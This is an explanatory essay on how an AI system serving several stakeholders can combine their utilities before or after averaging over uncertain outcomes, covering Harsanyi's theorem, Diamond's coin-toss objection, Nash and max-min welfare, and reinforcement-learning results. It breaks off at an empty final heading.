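# Combining stakeholders' values before or after averaging over uncertain outcomes

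## The two orders of averaging and when they disagree

When an AI system acts for several people at once, someone has to decide how to combine their interests into a single goal and, if the results of the system's actions are uncertain, how to average over the possible results. The two steps can come in either order, and for many rules that aim at fairness, the order changes which action ranks best. Mongin and Pivato, in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, trace the economic study of this problem to two papers by John Harsanyi, published in 1953 and 1955; the classic works on social welfare had left out uncertainty. Researchers who train software agents have since faced the same problem.

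*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an operator who opens and closes dam gates at the outlet of a lake. Farmers downstream want water stored for the irrigation season, while people on the shore want the lake low enough not to flood them. A program that sets the gates has to account for both groups without knowing how much rain will fall.

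### Two ways to score an uncertain option

A stakeholder is a person or group whose interests the system should count. A prospect (or lottery) is an option with uncertain outcomes. Each stakeholder's utility in an outcome is a number for how good that outcome is for them. An outcome is therefore a list of numbers, u = (u₁, …, uₙ), and a prospect is several such lists, each with a probability. A welfare function W turns one list into one number.

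That leaves a gap, because W takes a single list and a prospect contains several. There are two ways to close it.

- Ex ante aggregation averages each stakeholder's utility over the outcomes first, then combines the averages: W(E[u]), where E stands for the probability-weighted average.
- Ex post aggregation combines the utilities within each outcome first, then averages the results: E[W(u)].

The names are easy to confuse because "ex post" means "after the event", yet the ex post method combines people's utilities before averaging. The labels refer to when one assesses how people are doing, either before the uncertainty resolves, when they have only expectations, or after, when they have results.

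In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from numerical rewards, ex ante aggregation is called scalarised expected returns (SER) and ex post aggregation is called expected scalarised returns (ESR). Specialists confuse the two as well. Fan, Peng and colleagues (2022) state in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* that they maximise E[W], the ex post objective, but Siddique, Li and Cao (2026) list that work under SER in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. Checking the formula is therefore safer than relying on the label.

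### A coin toss against a compromise

Suppose a system serves two stakeholders and has two options. Option A is a fair coin toss between utilities (9, 1) and (1, 9). Option B gives (4, 4) for certain. Four welfare functions are enough for the comparison.

The sum adds the stakeholders' utilities, while Nash welfare multiplies them, which rewards balance. For example, (5, 5) and (9, 1) have the same sum, but their Nash welfare is 25 and 9. Max-min uses only the worst-off stakeholder's utility. The generalised Gini function sorts the utilities from lowest to highest and takes a weighted sum, with the most weight on the lowest. For two people, one version that Mongin and Pivato give is (3 × lower + higher) / 4. *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that the function becomes max-min as all the weight moves to the lowest utility.

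| Welfare function | A, ex ante | A, ex post | B, either order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Nash welfare (product) | 25 | 9 | 16 |
| Max-min | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Gini (weights ¾ and ¼) | 5 | 3 | 4 |

Ex ante, each stakeholder expects 5 from the coin toss, so A becomes the list (5, 5) and beats (4, 4) under any sensible rule. Ex post, both possible results of the toss are unequal, and every rule in the table except the sum penalizes A for that inequality.

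Both stakeholders prefer A if they judge only by their own expected utility, so the three ex post rules that choose B go against both preferences. Ex ante aggregation treats A exactly like a sure (5, 5), even though (5, 5) will never occur. Which fault is worse has been disputed since the economist Peter Diamond raised a similar coin-toss example against Harsanyi in 1967.

Machine learning researchers disagree about which order to use. Fan and colleagues use a starker version of the example, comparing a coin toss between (1, 0) and (0, 1) with a certain outcome that gives each person slightly less than a half. Ex ante Nash welfare favours the toss, though one person gets nothing every time, and they choose the ex post order to avoid calling such behaviour fair. Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, argue for the ex ante order.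 They say that expected welfare cannot guarantee fairness because the welfare function is non-linear, and that one must optimise the welfare of expected returns instead. This argument doesn't establish which objective is fair, because non-linearity only shows that the two differ.

### Why only a weighted sum is safe

The sum escaped the disagreement for a general reason: the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. The same goes for any weighted sum, with or without a constant added. Tu, Kantas and colleagues (2024), in *Scalarisation-based risk concepts for robust multi-objective optimisation*, list this among a handful of special cases in which the two steps commute. (Another arises when the designer replaces averaging with a worst-case calculation and also uses a max-min type of rule; a minimum of minimums is the same in any order.)

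With averaging, no other welfare function is safe for every prospect. Suppose the two orders do rank all prospects alike. Take any prospect, and set beside it a second one that gives each stakeholder, for certain, exactly the utility they could expect from the first. Ex ante the two tie, since they average to the same list. They must then tie ex post as well, which means that E[W(u)] = W(E[u]). This holds whatever prospect one started from, so W can have no curve or kink anywhere, and that leaves only the form

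W(u) = c + w₁u₁ + … + wₙuₙ.

The Gini function attaches its weights to ranks rather than to people, so when the coin in option A lands the other way, the larger weight moves to the other stakeholder. The function is therefore not a counterexample, even though it resembles a weighted sum.

Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, reached a related conclusion about rules that pick one allocation from each feasible set. If such a rule satisfies a linearity condition and never picks an allocation when another feasible one would be better for everyone, it must be utilitarian. If it satisfies only a concavity condition, and also ignores irrelevant alternatives, it must be either utilitarian or egalitarian. Myerson interprets both conditions in terms of whether the welfare analysis comes before or after the uncertainty resolves. Whether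 a designer should settle for a weighted sum, as Harsanyi's theorem suggests, is a separate question.

### Which way the gap runs

Most welfare functions that favour equality are concave: an even mixture of two lists scores at least as well as the average of their two scores. For a concave W, Jensen's inequality gives the direction of the gap for any number of outcomes:

E[W(u)] ≤ W(E[u]).

So the ex post score never exceeds the ex ante score, and the two are equal for a sure option. Therefore, if the two orders disagree about a risky option and a sure one, the ex ante order always ranks the risky option higher.

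When both options are risky, the comparison depends on the size of each gap. Mongin and Pivato compare a coin toss between (9, 81) and (81, 9) with one between (25, 64) and (64, 25), using the sum of square roots as W. Ex ante, the first gamble is better because it gives each person an expected 45, against 44.5 for the second. Ex post, the second is better because W is 13 however the coin lands, compared with 12 for the first.

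For costs, where lower is better, the inequality reverses. *Ex-ante versus Ex-post* (Barak and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) studies where to place one facility when people report their own locations and might lie. If two people live two units apart and a coin toss decides whose home gets the facility, each expects to travel one unit, the same as to a midpoint site, but one of them always travels two. The largest expected cost is therefore one unit, and the expected largest cost is two. The order of averaging also affects what a designer can achieve. When people live along a line, tossing a coin between the leftmost and rightmost reports gives nobody a reason to lie and minimises the largest expected cost. If the target is instead the expected largest cost, no mechanism that is truthful in expectation can guarantee better than 1.5 times the optimum. As the number of dimensions grows, the best guarantee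 approaches twice the optimum for both targets.

### Nash welfare is several rules

Some authors write Nash welfare as a product, some as a geometric mean (for two people, the square root of the product), and some as a sum of logarithms. All three forms rank sure options identically, and they also rank uncertain options identically ex ante. Ex post, they can rank uncertain options differently, because averaging depends on the spacing of the scores as well as their order.

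If option A instead gives each stakeholder a separate fair coin flip that pays 9 or 1, the four outcomes (9, 9), (9, 1), (1, 9) and (1, 1) are equally likely. Ex post, A's average product is 25, which is higher than B's 16. Its average geometric mean is 4, the same as B's, and its average sum of logarithms is log 9, which is lower than B's log 16. The choice between A and B under "ex post Nash welfare" therefore depends on which of these three formulas the designer averages.

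The product scores 25 in both orders here because the coins are separate, which makes the covariance of the two people's utilities zero. For two people, the average product equals the product of the averages plus this covariance. In the original option A, one person's gain was the other's loss, so the covariance was −16 and the average product was 9 instead of 25. Igarashi and Oh (2026) prove the general version for dividing up items of uncertain value in *Fair Division of Lotteries*. If the stakeholders' utilities are independent, the same allocation maximises product-form Nash welfare in both orders.

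The product is also not concave, so Jensen's inequality doesn't rule out an average product higher than the product of the average values. A coin toss between (10, 10) and (0, 0) has an average product of 50, more than the 49 of a guaranteed (7, 7), although each person's expected value from the toss is only 5. The geometric mean and the logarithm don't have this defect.

### What the average runs over

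The expectation E can cover three different sources of uncertainty. The world may be uncertain, like the rain over the reservoir. The system may randomise its own actions. Or the designer may not know which case will come up next, as with an assistant that will handle thousands of requests, some of which suit one stakeholder and some another. Igarashi and Oh separate the first two. They fix who gets which item and leave the items' value uncertain, whereas related work fixes the values and randomises who gets which item.

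Unlike the weather, randomising is under the system's control. Suppose the only actions available are (9, 1) for certain and (1, 9) for certain. Ex ante max-min gives each action a score of 1 and a coin toss between them a score of 5, so the system has a reason to toss. Ex post, the toss also scores 1. In general, a lottery's ex post score is the average of the scores of the actions in it, so it can never beat the best of them. The ex ante order can favour randomising, which is why Siddique, Li and Cao, who apply the Gini function to expected returns, find that random policies (rules for choosing actions) can be fairer than deterministic ones.

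When a policy is applied to many cases, it matters whether the same people return. If the same two people return a hundred times and the good results alternate between them, each receives about 5 per case, but if every case involves a new pair, nobody receives the average. Hayes and colleagues therefore base the choice of order on whether a user depends on many runs of a policy or on one.

A designer can also treat different sources of uncertainty differently. The gate-setting program could average each group's utility over the days of a season, combine the two groups' averages, and then average over wet and dry years. This method is ex ante with respect to days and ex post with respect to weather.

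### Expected fairness and fairness every time

Ex post aggregation scores each realised outcome and then averages the scores, so it makes outcomes fair only on average. Suppose a prospect gives two stakeholders (10, 10) with probability 0.9 and (10, 0) otherwise. Its expected minimum is 9, so ex post max-min ranks it far above a sure (4, 4), even though the second stakeholder gets nothing one time in ten. Barak and Talgam-Cohen state explicitly that their own ex post criterion is an expected maximum cost, not a requirement on every realisation. A guarantee for every outcome requires a separate constraint, such as a floor below which no stakeholder may fall.

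An example from Igarashi and Oh shows how much these notions can differ. Tina, who fishes only for tuna, and Sam, who fishes only for salmon, are dividing three fishing grounds. Two of the grounds each yield 5 tons of tuna and 5 tons of salmon. The third is unexplored and, independently for each species, holds 1,000 tons with probability 0.01 and otherwise none. If Tina takes both known grounds and Sam takes the unexplored one, each expects 10 tons and neither envies the other beforehand, but the chance that neither envies the other after the catch is 0.0099. If instead each takes a known ground and Sam also gets the unexplored one, Tina envies Sam beforehand, but the chance that neither envies the other after the catch is 0.99.

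Nash welfare in product form chooses the first division, by 100 to 75, and the order of averaging doesn't matter because the yields are independent. In this case, an ex post welfare function therefore selects the division that is almost never fair after the fact. The expected geometric mean selects the second division instead, which scores about 5.7 against 1 for the first.

### Whose 5 is bigger than whose 4

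All this arithmetic assumes that one stakeholder's numbers can be compared with another's, which people's choices alone can't establish. The expected value of a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility ranks a person's prospects, and multiplying the utility by any positive number and adding any constant doesn't change the ranking. The scale and zero point therefore have to come from information beyond those choices.

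Welfare functions differ in how much they require utilities to be comparable between people. Mongin and Pivato cite the economist Amartya Sen's point that a sum requires only comparable differences (whether her gain is bigger than his loss), while max-min requires comparable levels (whether she is worse off than he is). Fan and colleagues point out that maximizing Nash welfare leads to the same choice if one person's utilities are all multiplied by a constant. Nash welfare does, however, require a meaningful zero.

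These requirements can determine whether the two orders disagree. Multiplying the second stakeholder's utilities by ten in the original example turns option A into a toss between (9, 10) and (1, 90), and B into (4, 40). A then beats B by 5 to 4 under max-min in both orders. Adding 10 to everyone's original utilities instead makes the ex post product 209 for A and 196 for B, so the two orders no longer disagree under the product rule either.

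### A test for a given design

1. Write down W. If it is a weighted sum of the stakeholders' utilities, with or without a constant, the order makes no difference.
2. Look for uncertainty. If every available option has a certain result, including options that the system could create by randomising, the order makes no difference. The same holds if W is a plain product and the stakeholders' utilities are independent under every option.
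3. Otherwise, score the options both ways. If the same one wins, the order is harmless for this decision, though perhaps not for the next.
4. If different options win, change the utility scales and zero points within whatever range seems defensible and score them again. A disagreement that comes and goes means that the scales need settling before the order does.

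## Deciding whether a weighted sum is enough

A designer who uses a weighted sum doesn't have to choose whether to combine stakeholders' values before or after averaging over outcomes. A separate, well-known argument for using one comes from Harsanyi (1955), who proved in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* that only a weighted sum satisfies three modest-looking requirements.

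### Harsanyi's theorem

The requirements concern how the stakeholders and the system rank prospects.

1. Each stakeholder's ranking obeys the von Neumann–Morgenstern (vNM) axioms, so there is a utility function Uᵢ whose expected value reproduces it.
2. The system's own ranking obeys the same axioms, which gives it a utility function W.
3. The system respects the ex ante Pareto principle. If every stakeholder is indifferent between two prospects, so is the system. If at least one stakeholder prefers the first prospect and nobody prefers the second, the system prefers the first.

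Independence is the vNM axiom that matters most here. If p is better than q, then a 30% chance of p is better than a 30% chance of q, as long as the other 70% leads to the same thing in both cases.

Harsanyi's conclusion is that, for every prospect p,

W(p) = a₁U₁(p) + … + aₙUₙ(p) + b,

with positive weights. (Everyone must also use the same probabilities, and the theorem fails when they don't.)

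The proof for two people starts from indifference. If two prospects give both people the same expected utilities, both are indifferent, so the system must be too. W(p) therefore depends only on the pair (U₁(p), U₂(p)). Because U₁, U₂ and W are all vNM utilities, a lottery that yields p with probability t and q otherwise has utility tU₁(p) + (1 − t)U₁(q) for the first person, and the same formula holds for U₂ and W. Mixing two pairs of utilities thus mixes the corresponding values of W in the same proportions, so W must be linear in U₁ and U₂ up to a constant, or W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + b. If the first person prefers one prospect to another and the second is indifferent between them, the strict part of the Pareto principle requires the system to share that preference, so a₁ is positive. A pair of prospects with the roles reversed makes a₂ positive in the same way.

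An example shows how little freedom this leaves. Suppose the system gives a score of 0 to the utilities (0, 0), 6 to (10, 0) and 4 to (0, 10). Both stakeholders are indifferent between a sure (5, 5) and a fair coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10), so the system must be indifferent too. The toss scores 5, the average of 6 and 4, so a sure (5, 5) must also score 5, with no bonus for equality.

A designer who wants such a bonus must give up one of the requirements. According to *Social rationality, separability, and equity under uncertainty* (Fleurbaey, Gajdos and Zuber, 2010), economists have hesitated between an ex ante approach, which relaxes the rationality of the social ranking, and an ex post approach, which violates the Pareto principle. Ex ante max-min violates independence because it ranks a coin toss between (9, 1) and (1, 9) above either result. Ex post max-min violates the Pareto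 principle because it ranks a sure (4, 4) above the toss.

### Where the weights come from

The proof doesn't determine how large a₁ should be relative to a₂. If the designer assumes only the indifference half of the Pareto principle, the weights can be negative. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) assumes only this half so that a system may treat a sociopath's preference for an option as a reason against it.

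The weights also depend on the utility scales, which people's choices don't settle, so "equal weights" means nothing until someone fixes the scales. Harsanyi realised in 1955 that each observer would arrive at a personal weighting. He later proposed choosing scales that make the weights equal, but Mongin and Pivato object that this is trivially possible and that no assumption of the theorem justifies it. In Harsanyi's separate argument for equal weights, an impartial observer imagines having an equal chance of being any member of society, but this argument also doesn't fix the utility scales.

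One practical option is to rescale each stakeholder's utility to run from 0 to 1, a rule known as relative utilitarianism. The result depends on which outcomes the designer includes. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes one person who finds wearing a mask inconvenient and another who will fall severely ill if the first goes without one. If these are the only two outcomes, rescaling gives the first and second person utilities of (0, 1) with the mask and (1, 0) without it, so inconvenience and severe illness count the same. Adding outcomes in which the first person falls ill would shrink the inconvenience to a sensible size, but somebody still has to decide that being ill is about as bad for one person as for the other.

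### Risk attitudes and welfare

Even with the scales settled, it isn't obvious what a sum of vNM utilities measures. Sen, and later the economist John Weymark, objected that these utilities may record attitudes to risk and not amounts of welfare. Suppose someone prefers $500 for certain to a fair coin toss between $1,000 and nothing. Then U(500) > ½U(1000) + ½U(0), which rearranges to

U(500) − U(0) > U(1000) − U(500).

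As Mongin and Pivato explain, this only restates the original choice and isn't evidence that the first $500 does the person more good than the second. Suppose the utilities of $0, $500 and $1,000 are 1, 2 and 2.5. Ranking prospects by the cube of their expected utility gives the same ranking, but the cubes are 1, 8 and about 15.6, which make the second $500 seem to do more good. Choices between gambles therefore can't show which set of numbers measures welfare.

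Stakeholders' attitudes to risk affect a weighted sum even when a decision involves no risk. Suppose two stakeholders divide $100. The first is risk-averse, with a utility of 10 times the square root of the dollars received. The second is risk-neutral, with a utility equal to the number of dollars received. Both utilities run from 0 for nothing to 100 for the whole amount. Their unweighted sum is highest when the first stakeholder gets $25 and the second gets $75. If there is more money to divide, the first still gets $25 and the second gets the rest. Different weights would change this $25 limit but not remove it.

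Mongin and Pivato defend Harsanyi up to a point, following a 1998 paper by Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont. The objection establishes that the vNM axioms don't guarantee that utility measures welfare, but the claim that vNM utility fails to measure welfare needs separate support. Economists have found additional axioms that rule out transformations such as cubing, and Mongin and Pivato would judge each set of axioms on its merits.

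Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, goes further and calls the critique "a semantic storm in a teacup". Greaves tentatively argues that, before decision theory, "well-being" didn't refer to any one numerical scale. If so, Harsanyi wasn't confusing vNM utility with an established quantity, and was entitled to pick the vNM scale and then investigate whether overall good is a sum on that scale.

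Greaves may well be right about the word, but that doesn't make the $25 cut-off any more acceptable. A designer who dislikes the cut-off can doubt one of Harsanyi's requirements, or can measure utility by something other than choices between gambles. But the theorem gives no reason to add up utilities measured another way.

### Caution instead of expected utility

Harsanyi required the system to maximise expected utility. Zuber (2015), in *Harsanyi's theorem without the sure-thing principle*, proves that a designer can't escape the weighted sum by making the system more cautious than that, for example by having it judge each prospect under the worst of several probability estimates. Zuber lets both the stakeholders and the system depart from expected utility, provided that their rankings are complete, consistent and continuous, and obey independence when the probabilities are known. The rankings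 must also respect statewise dominance, which means that a prospect is better if it turns out better however the uncertainty resolves. Zuber also assumes that each stakeholder cares about some choice that leaves everyone else indifferent. Under these conditions, the system can respect the Pareto principle only if everyone, including the system, maximises expected utility with the same probabilities. The system's utility must then be a weighted sum.

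Suppose a designer considers (4, 4) better than either outcome of the coin toss between (9, 1) and (1, 9). Then a sure (4, 4) is better however the coin lands, so it is better than the toss by statewise dominance. But both stakeholders prefer the toss, so the toss is better by the Pareto principle. This contradiction doesn't depend on how the system itself handles probabilities, so making the system more cautious doesn't resolve it.

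Mongin and Pivato (2015), in *Ranking multidimensional alternatives and uncertain prospects*, reach the same conclusion in a more general setting. A prospect can be laid out as a table with a row for each person and a column for each way the uncertainty could resolve. A ranking that allows assessment both row by row, as the Pareto principle does, and column by column, as statewise dominance does, has to score each cell separately and add the scores. Hayashi and Lombardi (2018), in *Fair social decision under uncertainty and belief disagreements*, conclude that anyone concerned about fairness must choose between the ex ante and ex post approaches.

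### One reward for a learning agent

Reinforcement learning has its own version of the theorem. An agent usually learns from a Markovian reward, a single number that depends only on the current state and action. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study which goals such a reward can express when there are several objectives, which could belong to different stakeholders. Each objective has its own reward function, and the overall goal ranks policies by their expected return on each objective, which makes it an ex ante goal. They prove that if any single Markovian reward ranks all policies the same way as the goal, then some weighted sum of the original rewards does too.

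Skalse and Abate call this an analogue of Harsanyi's theorem, but it doesn't follow directly from his. Harsanyi's proof can use any lottery over outcomes, whereas an agent can produce only those its environment and policies allow.

Max-min fails the test unless one stakeholder does at least as badly as everyone else under every policy, in which case the designer can use that stakeholder's reward. Ex ante max-min ranks the coin toss between (9, 1) and (1, 9) above both actions. No single reward can do this, because the toss's expected return is always halfway between those of the two actions. Goals that put stakeholders in a strict order of priority, or count how many of them reach a threshold, also fail except in degenerate cases.

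Skalse and Abate also prove that a Markovian reward can't express an ex post goal that applies a curved function to even one total return, such as one that ranks a guaranteed 5 above a 50% chance of 11.

These results assume that the reward has to rank every policy correctly, which is a demanding standard. If the designer only wants one particular policy to be optimal, and that policy always takes the same action in the same state, a suitable reward always exists. Skalse and Abate defend the stricter standard by arguing that agents in complex environments often can't find the best policy, so the reward has to rank imperfect ones correctly too. That seems reasonable for a reward used in training. It may still be possible to train an agent on max-min, though, because specialised algorithms don't have to reduce the goal to one Markovian reward.

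### Stakeholders who discount the future differently

Weighted sums have a problem of their own when some stakeholders are more patient than others. In reinforcement learning, a discount factor between 0 and 1 sets how much a reward counts if it arrives one step later. Pitis gives the example of an agent that chooses between work and play at every step. Play earns 0.5 each time, with a discount factor of 0.5, while work earns 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two discounted totals gives these values:

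| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play once and then work. But at the next step the agent faces the same choice with the same weights, so it plays again, and it ends up playing forever, which is the worst plan in the table. Pitis presents this as one person's procrastination, but it could also happen to a household robot that serves an impatient person and a patient one.

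This problem also arises with other numbers. Pitis proves that if stakeholders can have any discount factors, no system whose preferences ignore the past can satisfy the vNM axioms, the indifference half of the Pareto principle, dynamic consistency and two technical conditions all at once. Dynamic consistency means that today's preferences about tomorrow's actions match tomorrow's preferences. Stakeholders may discount the future by different factors at each step, but the system has only one factor of its own. Fixed weights work only if all these factors are equal.

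Pitis solves this by multiplying each stakeholder's weight by that stakeholder's discount factor at every step. In the example, the weights after the first step are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Working from then on scores 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, while playing once more and then working scores 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.68, so the agent keeps to its plan. The agent has to remember only one extra number per stakeholder.

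This consistency reduces the impatient stakeholder's influence. After ten steps, the patient one has about 357 times as much weight. Pitis therefore also proposes a compromise in which the influence of past preferences gradually fades, so that the initial preferences don't govern the agent forever. A designer who chose a weighted sum to avoid a decision about uncertainty may therefore still have to decide how to weight preferences over time.

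### The theorem in AI alignment

Some alignment researchers cite Harsanyi's theorem to justify averaging the utilities of a model's users. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) do so in *The Sign Estimator* for language models that learn from people's comparisons of texts. Their version of the theorem also requires social preferences to treat users symmetrically, which makes the weights equal. They acknowledge in a footnote that their utilities describe sure outcomes, whereas the theorem concerns lotteries.

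In the model, a utility difference of 1 means that a user picks the better text about 73% of the time. The scale therefore measures how consistently people choose between texts, not how they would rank gambles. Average utility on this scale may still be a sensible target, but Harsanyi's theorem doesn't establish that.

Tan and colleagues reject the argument from Harsanyi more broadly. They argue that people may find some options impossible to compare, in which case no single utility function represents their preferences. They also distinguish people's preferences about their own welfare from the preferences a developer collects, such as annotators' ratings of how harmful a text is. If most annotators are insensitive to some form of discrimination, a system that learns from their pooled ratings will almost certainly cause harm. Tan and colleagues suggest giving priority to the people whom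 the harm would affect most, or giving copyright holders a veto over the copying of their work. Such rules might work better in practice even for someone who accepts the weighted sum as an ideal.

They also object to a single system that optimises for all of humanity. They consider such planning computationally intractable and argue that no developer who could realistically build an impartial planner has the incentive to do so. They would prefer many systems, each following standards that its stakeholders negotiate for its role.

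These objections apply just as much to a max-min planner for all of humanity, but much less to a system with a narrow job, such as setting dam gates for farmers and lakeside residents. Negotiation doesn't remove the original problem either, because the two groups would still have to agree on how the system should weigh a flood in a wet year against a failed harvest in a dry one.

### What a weighted sum cannot express

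For a narrow system with agreed utility scales, the main reason to reject a weighted sum is that it doesn't account for how utility is spread between stakeholders. With equal weights, utilities of (10, 0) for two stakeholders score the same as (5, 5). Unequal weights don't fix this, because they are assigned to particular people, not to whoever is worse off. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, (9, 1) scores 5.8, (5, 5) scores 5 and (1, 9) scores 4.2, so the first stakeholder is favoured even when they already have far more. A weighted sum also never ranks a coin toss above both of its possible results, which was Diamond's objection.

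A weighted sum can still favour an equal spread of money. If two stakeholders each have utility equal to the square root of their dollars, giving them $45 each produces a total utility of about 13.4, compared with 12 for a split of $81 and $9. But the strength of this preference comes from the stakeholders' own aversion to risk, and the designer can't add more concern for equality.

To check whether a weighted sum is enough, a designer can fix the utility scales and ask whether (4, 4) is better than both (9, 1) and (1, 9). No positive weights produce that ranking. The two unequal outcomes average to (5, 5), so at least one of them always scores higher than (4, 4). A designer who still prefers (4, 4) to both needs a different welfare function, and therefore has to choose whether to combine stakeholders' values before or after averaging over uncertain outcomes.

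## Choosing between fair chances and fair results

A designer who finds a weighted sum inadequate has to decide whether to equalise people's chances before the uncertainty resolves or their results afterwards. Economists usually start from Diamond's two-page comment criticising Harsanyi, published in 1967. The economist Robert Strotz had used similar examples since 1958, but Diamond's became standard.

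### A coin toss for one indivisible good

Two people, A and B, have equal claims to a good that they can't share. Having it is worth 1 to either of them, and going without is worth 0. One policy is to toss a fair coin for it, and the other is to give it to A.

| Policy | Heads (A, B) | Tails (A, B) | Expected utility (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (½, ½) |
| Always A | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

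Total utility is 1 in every case, so a sum with equal weights ranks the policies equally. Diamond thought the coin toss was strictly better because it gives B "a fair shake". Ex ante max-min also ranks the coin toss higher, by ½ to 0. But an ex post rule that treats A and B alike gives (1, 0) and (0, 1) the same score, so it ranks the policies equally. According to Mongin and Pivato, economists now read the example as a problem for egalitarians as well as for Harsanyi, because a policy can equalize chances without equalizing results.

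Sen added that the example is persuasive only if A's utility levels are comparable with B's. If B might be better off without the good than A would be with it, giving it to A could be the fair thing to do.

Harsanyi had two replies. In *Do Welfare Economists Have a Special Exemption from Bayesian Rationality?* (1975), he argued that anyone who decides for society should meet the same standards of rationality as an individual, which for him meant maximising expected utility. Sen answered that this assumes what is in dispute, since Diamond's example tests whether those standards are right.

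The other reply relies on what Harsanyi called the "great lottery of life". An impartial observer is equally likely to turn out to be A or B. Under "always A", the observer has a ½ chance of being A and getting the good. Under the coin toss, the observer has a ½ chance of getting it, whichever person they turn out to be. The chances are the same, so the toss adds nothing from this standpoint.

Simon Grant and colleagues responded in 2010 that a lottery over who one is and a lottery over what one gets needn't obey the same axioms. If the observer would rather face a risk about what they get than the same risk about who they are, the result is an ex ante rule that favours equality by summing concave functions of people's expected utilities. This is a good answer to Harsanyi because B actually exists and will certainly go without under "always A", and an imaginary chance of having been A doesn't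 help B.

### Why chances might matter

Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal turned Diamond's intuition into an axiom in 1992. Suppose the system is indifferent between two prospects, but some stakeholders prefer one and some prefer the other. A lottery between the two prospects must then rank above both. Epstein and Segal also assume the ex ante Pareto principle, expected utility for individuals, and a symmetry condition: if two prospects are equally good, a 75–25 lottery between them is as good as a 25–75 one. For two people, the score then has the form

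αU_A + βU_B + γU_A² + δU_B² + εU_AU_B,

where U_A and U_B are expected utilities and the Greek letters are constants. The product form of Nash welfare is the special case with only the last term. It gives a score of 9 to either (9, 1) or (1, 9), 21 to a 75–25 lottery between them, and 25 to an even one.

These axioms describe a preference for randomising without justifying it. Contractualists, who hold that a policy must be justifiable to each person it affects, offer a possible justification. If nobody knows how the coin will land, each person has reason to accept a policy that improves everyone's prospects. The philosopher Johann Frick defends a view of this kind for social risks such as mass vaccination. He holds that the prospect each person faced must be justifiable to them, even if it later turns out badly for some.

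Adler and Sanchirico (2006), in *Inequality and Uncertainty*, doubt that the contractualist tradition supports an ex ante welfare function. John Rawls, its best-known modern representative, was concerned with the distribution of goods such as income, not well-being itself. T. M. Scanlon allows that the people making the imagined agreement may care about more than their own interests. Such people might reject a lottery because it would create inequality, even if it improved everyone's prospects.

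### After the coin has landed

Ex ante aggregation can violate statewise dominance. In an example that Mongin and Pivato take from Adler and Sanchirico, the choice is between a coin toss that gives (4, 0) or (0, 4) and a sure (3, 1). The total is always 4, and (3, 1) is more equal than either result of the toss. A rule that favours equality and treats both people alike therefore ranks (3, 1) higher however the coin lands. But the toss gives each person an expected 2, while the sure option gives the worse-off person only 1, so ex ante max-min ranks the toss higher.

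The decision may also change once the coin has landed. Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, imagines a mother with one treat and two children. She would rather toss a coin than give the treat to either child outright. If the first child wins, she can hand over the treat or toss again. If she applies her original preference again, she tosses again, and the same reasoning applies after every toss.

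Adler and Sanchirico show how much utility this could waste. In their example, a planner has 100 units of utility to give to one of two people and loses one unit for every toss after the first. The welfare function is the sum of the two utilities minus half the difference between them. With T units left, stopping scores T/2 because one person gets everything. Tossing once more seems to score T − 1 because each person then expects half of what remains. The planner therefore keeps tossing until only 2 units are left.

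Foresight reduces the waste but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose the planner works backwards, taking later decisions into account, and stops whenever stopping and tossing score the same. With 64 units left, stopping scores 32, and so does tossing again, because the tosses would continue until 32 units remained. The planner therefore stops at 64. With 100 units left, stopping scores only 50, so the planner tosses down to 64 and wastes 36 units, while a planner who honours the first toss wastes none.

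The economist Peter Hammond argues for the ex post order because it is the only one of the two that keeps plans consistent over time for welfare functions in general. Adler and Sanchirico agree, and add that an ex ante planner who foresees this inconsistency might commit in advance not to redistribute later, then regret the commitment once the losers are known.

Machina answers that the mother has no reason to toss again, because the child who lost has already had a fair chance. The argument for a second toss assumes that only future possibilities matter. *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* (1990) quotes him as saying that this assumption is a version of separability applied over time, where separability is the requirement to assess each possible result independently of the others. Someone who prefers the coin toss has already rejected separability, so it can't be used to show that they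 are inconsistent.

Fleurbaey (2010) reports in *Assessing risky social situations* that Epstein and Segal similarly answer that decisions can depend on the past and that the planner can calculate expected utilities at only one relevant time. In *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, Bradley and Stefánsson explain the preference for a toss by suggesting that a half chance of a good can be worth more than half the good. They argue that a person who values chances this way can reasonably let past chances affect present choices without becoming inconsistent.

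These replies remove the charge of irrationality, but they leave the designer to choose the "relevant time". If a system starts calculating chances after the first toss, the loser's chances are zero and a second toss looks fairer.

Equal expected utilities can also arise without any fair procedure. Adler and Sanchirico adapt an example from the philosopher John Broome in which an official must give an item to one of two people. One policy gives it to the shorter person, and everyone can see who that is. The other gives it to whichever person genealogical research shows to have less Jewish ancestry. Before the research, each person has an even chance under the second policy, but that doesn't make it fairer than the first. An AI system that calculates people's chances from its own uncertainty could likewise judge a policy fair only because it doesn't know whom the policy favors.

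A designer can avoid both problems by specifying a procedure in advance, such as one toss of a fair coin, and having the system stick to the result. Adler and Sanchirico acknowledge that choosing rules once can prevent inconsistency, but they object that the resulting decisions might no longer depend on well-being alone. That matters to them because they want to find the best version of a theory in which only well-being counts, but a designer has much less reason to worry about it.

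### Overruling a unanimous preference

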